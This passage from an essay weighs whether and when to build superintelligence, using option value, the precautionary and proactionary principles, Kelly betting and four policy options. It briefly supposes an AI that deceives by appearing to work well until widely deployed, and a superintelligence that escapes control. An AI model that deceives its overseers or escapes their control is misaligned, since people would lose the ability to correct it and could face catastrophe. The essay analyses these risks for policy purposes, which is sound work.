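Brauner and Grosse-Holz's main argument is that future people will probably value some of what we value and some things we are indifferent to, but are very unlikely to value exactly what we consider bad. If future people are powerful enough to get what they want, the result should be good on balance. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that if humanity died out, aliens or an uncontrolled AI might settle space and do worse. They conclude that reducing extinction risk is good in expectation on most views that judge actions by their consequences, though only neutral on some.

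This argument underrates suffering that people cause while pursuing other goals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that people developed factory farming to get meat, not to hurt animals. Someone in 1921 who expected animals to be treated more kindly over the next century because morality had been improving would have been badly wrong. People could find the suffering of digital minds even easier to ignore than that of chickens.

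Good futures may also be harder to create than bad ones. If a really good world needs freedom, friendship, knowledge, beauty and happiness, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of being achieved, the chance of getting all five is only about 33 per cent. Intense pain alone is enough to make a world very bad.

The point about other settlers is weaker than it looks for most causes of extinction. If human expansion would be bad, preventing extinction helps only if other settlers would cause enough extra suffering to make up for the chance that none would come. If the chance that someone else would come is 25 per cent, they would have to cause more than four times as much suffering as humans would. Extinction caused by AI is different, because the other settler would already be here. Preventing it would then help only if the AI would cause more suffering than people would, and it might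 cause less if it had no interest in creating creatures like us.

The deepest disagreement is about whether happiness can make up for agony. If enough happiness always can, a world where billions of people are tortured could be better than one where everyone is perfectly happy, as long as it also contained enough people whose lives were barely worth living. Many people find that unacceptable. But if nothing can make up for agony, one tortured person would outweigh any number of happy ones, and it would be better if humanity had never existed. Even someone who accepts that has strong reasons not to try to cause extinction, including the risk of making things worse and other people's wishes, and can instead work on making the future less cruel.

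### The same launch under each view

The table shows whether each view would justify the launch, which still has a 10 per cent risk of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of very long lives.

| View | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today count | Much better than never building | Superintelligence could not slow ageing |
| All possible future people count | Worse than a long wait that makes it safer | Waiting would not reduce the risk |
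| Bad outcomes deserve extra weight | Better than never building if the benefits are very large | The benefits would be modest |
| People have rights against serious risks | Wrong without their consent | The risk fell to a level people accept from ordinary technology |
| Humanity's survival matters for its own sake | Worse than never building, if it matters enough | Humanity would be in as much danger without superintelligence |
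| AI successors count as much as people | Less bad if it fails than it seems | The machines would feel nothing, or would suffer |
| Preventing suffering comes first | Probably bad, even if everyone survives | Other settlers would cause much more suffering |

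## Whether uncertainty is a reason to wait

Someone who is unsure which of these views is right may still be able to choose a policy. If people will know more in ten years, and nobody can undo a disastrous launch, waiting may be the best choice even though it is unknown whether superintelligence would do more good than harm.

### What a later decision is worth

Economists first made this argument about developing wilderness. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that the chance to decide later has value in itself, as did Claude Henry in the same year. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the idea using a tract of land that its owner can develop now or later. Development is irreversible, and by the later date the owner will know whether the land is worth more developed or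 wild.

An owner who commits today has to pick whichever use looks better on average. An owner who waits can pick whichever use turns out to be better. The difference is the option value:

**option value = average value of the best later choice − value of the choice that looks best today**

The option value of waiting can never be negative, and it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. But waiting also has costs, such as the income the land would have earned in the meantime, and these may be larger than the option value.

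Suppose that never building superintelligence is worth 0, success is worth 100 and failure is worth −100. These numbers are invented, and the scale differs from the earlier one. If the chance of success is 60 per cent, building now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100, or 20.

Now suppose that people wait until they know whether superintelligence would be good or bad, and that waiting loses them 10. There is a 60 per cent chance that they find it would be good, build it and get 100. Otherwise they don't build it and get 0. The expected value of waiting is 60 − 10, or 50, which is much better than building now, even though building now would probably go well.

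Waiting also beats never building, which is worth 0. With these payoffs, waiting is the best choice for anyone who puts the chance of success between 10 and 90 per cent. So option value is an argument against both haste and a permanent ban.

### When waiting pays

Fisher points out that postponing a decision has option value only if people learn something in the meantime. If they learn nothing, they will face the same 60 per cent odds afterwards and will have lost 10 by waiting.

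Imperfect knowledge may be enough to justify waiting. If researchers' verdict is right 80 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 30, which is still better than building now. Below 70 per cent, building now is better. The test in an earlier example passed 95 per cent of safe models but also 80 per cent of dangerous ones, and waiting for the result of a test like that would be worth only 15.

Waiting may also make superintelligence safer. If a delay raised the chance of success from 60 to 80 per cent, waiting would be worth 50 even if nobody learned in advance whether the outcome would be good or bad.

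A slowdown that achieves neither can increase the danger, because people spend longer living with risky systems. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company moving from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of losing control for good. If safety research achieved nothing, a rule that cut the share of computing power used for developing stronger models would raise that chance by 5.4 percentage points, and a rule that made the company do its research with older models would raise it by 16.8 points.

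An early pause would lower the chance by 4.7 points even if nobody learned anything, because the company's computing power would keep growing during the pause and the company would later pass through the most dangerous stages faster. This depends on the doubtful assumption that moving faster doesn't make each step more dangerous.

Others have to wait too. Suppose there is a probability q that a rival builds superintelligence during the delay, with even odds of success. The rival's launch is worth 0 on average, so waiting is worth

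**60 × (1 − q) − 10**

This is more than 20 only if q is below one half. If the rival is careless and has only a 30 per cent chance of success, waiting is better only if q is below 30 per cent. If the rival is as careful as everyone else, waiting is better as long as q is below 75 per cent.

The leaders of some rival companies say they would support stopping together, though whether anyone can hold rivals back is a separate question. In January, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so", and Amodei agreed. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies in this position. In the model, if each company learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may continue until a disaster happens.

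### Bans that outlast their purpose

Waiting also makes sense only if people can end the wait. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how companies decide when to adopt AI, notes that an option requires a credible right to act later and a meaningful decision to make then. A ban that nobody can lift meets neither requirement.

The risk of a permanent ban lowers the value of waiting in the same way as the risk that a rival builds first. If there is a 50 per cent chance that a ban would stay in force after researchers found that superintelligence would be good, waiting is worth 20, no more than building now. When both risks are present, smaller probabilities are enough. With a 30 per cent chance that a rival builds first and, if none does, a 30 per cent chance that the ban never ends, waiting is worth slightly less than building now.

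A temporary ban could become permanent through habit. Bostrom worries that the people in charge could keep putting off a launch, like a swimmer who has resolved to swim but balks at the cold water. The same delays could happen even if everyone's preferences stayed consistent over time. If the people with influence are usually neither very old nor very sick, they will prefer to wait a few decades, and by then others like them will have taken over and will also prefer to wait.

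Vested interests could also keep a ban in place. Inspectors' jobs would depend on it, and it would protect companies that superintelligence might put out of business. Officials would be blamed for approving a disastrous launch, but few people would blame them for deaths that an earlier launch might have prevented. Bostrom also thinks a ban is more likely to become permanent if it results from a political movement that stigmatises the idea of superintelligence.

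The conditions for lifting a ban could also be too strict. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, favours giving society the ability to slow AI down. But in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he criticises advocates who would demand a formal proof or an extremely thorough consensus before development could resume. He would rather have standards for each new level of capability, with a realistic way of meeting them.

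An expiry date would help, since legislators would have to renew the ban to keep it in force. But the ban might then lapse before anyone had learned enough.

### What people lose while they wait

Waiting can do irreversible harm, although the option argument treats only building as irreversible. People who die during the wait cannot be brought back, and an earlier launch might have saved them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, notes more generally in its account of option value that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too.

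Climate policy raises the same problem, because greenhouse gases build up while governments wait for better evidence. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but acting early is better if they learn slowly and the climate might change abruptly. Realistic estimates usually favour acting soon. Supporters of a ban could use the same argument for acting before an intelligence explosion, and opponents could use it for building superintelligence sooner to prevent deaths from ageing.

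How much these deaths matter to the decision depends on how bad failure would be compared with how good success would be. On Bostrom's assumptions, success gives the average living person 1,360 extra years and failure takes away 40. On the scale of the worked example, that makes success worth 100 and failure only about −3. Building now is then worth about 59, and knowing the sign for certain would add only about 1.2. At today's death rate, deaths during the wait would cancel that gain in about two and a half years. (Bostrom's longer delays are justified because waiting makes superintelligence safer.)

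If failure is as bad as success is good, perfect knowledge adds 40 to the expected value and could justify waiting decades. The option value of waiting is therefore a much stronger argument for someone who thinks extinction would also destroy the value of countless future lives.

Carlsmith thinks some delay is worthwhile on either view. He assumes yearly risks of about 0.75 per cent for a person and 0.1 per cent for humanity, close to those in the earlier calculations, and estimates that another year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks researchers could easily manage that for a few years, though maybe not for decades. That seems right if the initial risk is 20 per cent or more, but if it is 1 per cent, there would very quickly be no risk left to remove.

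### Precaution and the proactionary reply

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for acting before the evidence is complete. In its weak form, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In its strong form, the principle forbids an activity until its proponents have shown that it is safe.

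The weak form is hard to reject. It rebuts the claim that governments should ignore superintelligence until somebody proves it dangerous. But it doesn't determine which measures to take, and nobody can tell whether a ban would do more good than harm without estimating what people would lose under it.

The strong form of the precautionary principle does support a ban, and the Future of Life Institute's demand for a scientific consensus on safety resembles it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form forbids too much. Forgoing a technology can also be dangerous, so a government that applied the principle consistently would also have to forbid the ban until someone had shown that the ban was safe.

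Nuclear power is a popular example of how caution about one danger can make another worse. In a passage quoted in *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that the activists who fought it in the 1970s and 1980s were certain they were saving the world. By making reactors slow and expensive to build, they increased people's reliance on fossil fuels and helped to cause today's climate problems. The activists deserve only part of the blame, because reactors had other financial troubles.

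The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote the essay, agrees about nuclear power but draws a different conclusion about AI. A faulty reactor fails in a limited and visible way, while a faulty AI might appear to work well until millions of copies were in use. If such deception is likely, this is a good reason to treat AI differently. But the objection to the strong principle still stands, because the benefits of AI that people would give up might also be larger than those of nuclear power.

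Klotz applies the precautionary principle to the machines. He argues that people who create a new kind of intelligent being are responsible for ensuring that it can flourish. That duty would give developers a reason to wait even if superintelligence posed no danger to humans.

The philosopher Max More proposed a rival rule, the proactionary principle, in the 2000s. It puts the burden of proof on people who want to restrict a technology. They must count the benefits that a restriction would prevent, rely on scientific evidence instead of popular fears, and choose measures in proportion to the likely harm. Under this rule, people should mostly learn about new technologies by trying them and correcting what goes wrong.

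This is a sensible rule for most inventions. Nobody could have foreseen every problem with cars or the internet, and societies have had time to deal with many of them. But the rule relies on people surviving their mistakes, and MIRI thinks they would not survive a mistake with superintelligence. Learning from weaker AI first would help only if dangerous behaviour appears while it can still be controlled.

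### Staking everything on one bet

Alexander's main argument uses a hypothetical gambler who starts with $1,000 and can bet any amount on a coin toss once a day, double or nothing. The gambler guesses correctly 75 per cent of the time, so each dollar bet becomes $1.50 on average. A gambler who bets everything five times in a row will have almost $7,600 on average, but has a 76 per cent chance of ending up with nothing.

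The Kelly rule tells the player to bet the share f of their money that makes it grow fastest in the long run. If p is the chance of winning, that is the share that maximises

**p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)**

The answer is f = 2p − 1, or half the player's money when p is 75 per cent. A typical player who follows this rule will have about $690,000 after 50 bets, while one who bets everything each time will almost certainly be broke.

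Alexander thinks science and technology are very good bets overall and that society should keep making them. But betting on a technology that could destroy the world risks everything at once. If people tried ten technologies like nuclear power, each with even odds of going well, they would probably suffer some accidents and still end up much better off. With ten technologies like AI at the same odds, their chance of surviving would be 1 in 1,024.

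The argument assumes that there will be more good bets. A player who goes broke on the first day loses the money and every later chance to win. If superintelligence is only the first of many valuable opportunities, extinction would destroy them all, which is a strong reason to wait for better odds. But Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make. If he was right, humanity would face one such bet instead of ten, and the calculation about long-run growth wouldn't apply. The decision would then depend on how much better success would be than the baseline.

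The Kelly rule also assumes that a player who refuses to bet keeps the money. But people who refuse to build superintelligence still die, and humanity still faces pandemics and wars. For an old person with no other hope of a longer life, refusing seems closer to losing the money than to keeping it.

Taken literally, the rule is far too strict. It forbids staking everything unless winning is certain, so it would rule out even a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction. Alexander doesn't apply it that strictly. He accepts that every technology has some tiny chance of destroying the world, and he finds the prospect of never building AI "pretty depressing".

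The rule could even support developing AI in the tested stages described earlier, taking larger steps as long as the previous ones go well. This approach is reasonable if no single step can ruin everyone.

### Four policies compared

Governments could choose a permanent ban, a conditional prohibition, paced development or full speed, which means building now. The next table applies the worked example to all four. The conditional prohibition lowers the payoff by 10 and shows for certain whether superintelligence would be good or harmful. Pacing lowers the payoff by 3, but the answer it gives is right only 80 per cent of the time. The chance of success is 60 per cent in every row except the last.

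| Circumstances | Permanent ban | Conditional prohibition | Paced development | Full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to plan | 0 | 50 | 37 | 20 |
| Nobody learns anything | 0 | 10 | 17 | 20 |
| A rival may build first (60% chance under prohibition, 30% under pacing) | 0 | 14 | 25 | 20 |
| The prohibition has a 60% chance of never ending | 0 | 14 | 37 | 20 |
| The chance of success is only 5% | 0 | −5 | −3 | −90 |

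Every policy is best in at least one row. The table shows what would have to be true for each policy to be best, but it can't show which one is best in reality, because the results depend largely on invented costs and probabilities.

A permanent ban is justified only if we are nearly certain that superintelligence would be bad, or have good reason to think that it would probably be bad and that nobody could ever find out more. Someone who simply doesn't know whether it would be good or bad has no reason to prefer a permanent ban to a reversible one. A permanent ban might be easier to enforce, since inspectors wouldn't have to allow research that could also speed up development, but it would end the research that might show superintelligence to be safe.

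A conditional prohibition has the most to gain from waiting, but it also depends on the most things going right. It works best if it allows plenty of safety research, sets conditions that scientists could realistically meet, and binds every country that could build superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* shows what such a delay might look like. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade spent on alignment. Even with this delay, change would feel faster than in any period in history, and only 8 per cent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. People could therefore have much of what they want from AI during the delay, but they would also face enormous disruption.

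Paced development lets people learn from each new system before building the next. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI systems above a certain level of capability appear. According to Gan, the group suggests limiting the existential risk each company may create, for example to 1 per cent a month. Risk would still accumulate under that limit, and a company that took the full 1 per cent every month for 30 months would have a 26 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

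Gan finds that a company could do much better by putting all its computing power into safety research for a year, then developing its models at the original pace. Its computing power would have quadrupled by then, so development would take only an eighth of the total instead of half, leaving the rest for more safety research. The chance of losing control would drop from 75 per cent to 8 per cent or less, provided safety research was at least 69 per cent as productive as the model's central estimate. If it was only half as productive, no rule could keep the monthly risk under the model's limit without delaying development by more than a year. These inputs are judgments, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

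Customers would also get nothing for the first 30 months, even though they would lose only 13 per cent of the value of the company's services over five years. A company with competitors would be unlikely to choose that on its own.

Developing AI at full speed makes sense if people would learn little by waiting, if a careless rival is close behind, or if success would be so good that the possibility of failure barely lowers the expected value. Supporters can also argue that building stronger systems is the quickest way to learn about them. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* makes a similar case for companies, which can learn more from a small trial than from waiting. But a trial is useful only if the company can still abandon the project, and it may be impossible to abandon a superintelligence that has escaped control.

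*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that governments avoid overregulating AI for now while building the ability to regulate it well later. This would preserve some ability to stop development without slowing progress much. It would fail if the danger became clear only when it was too late to act, so a government relying on it would need to decide in advance what evidence would make it stop.
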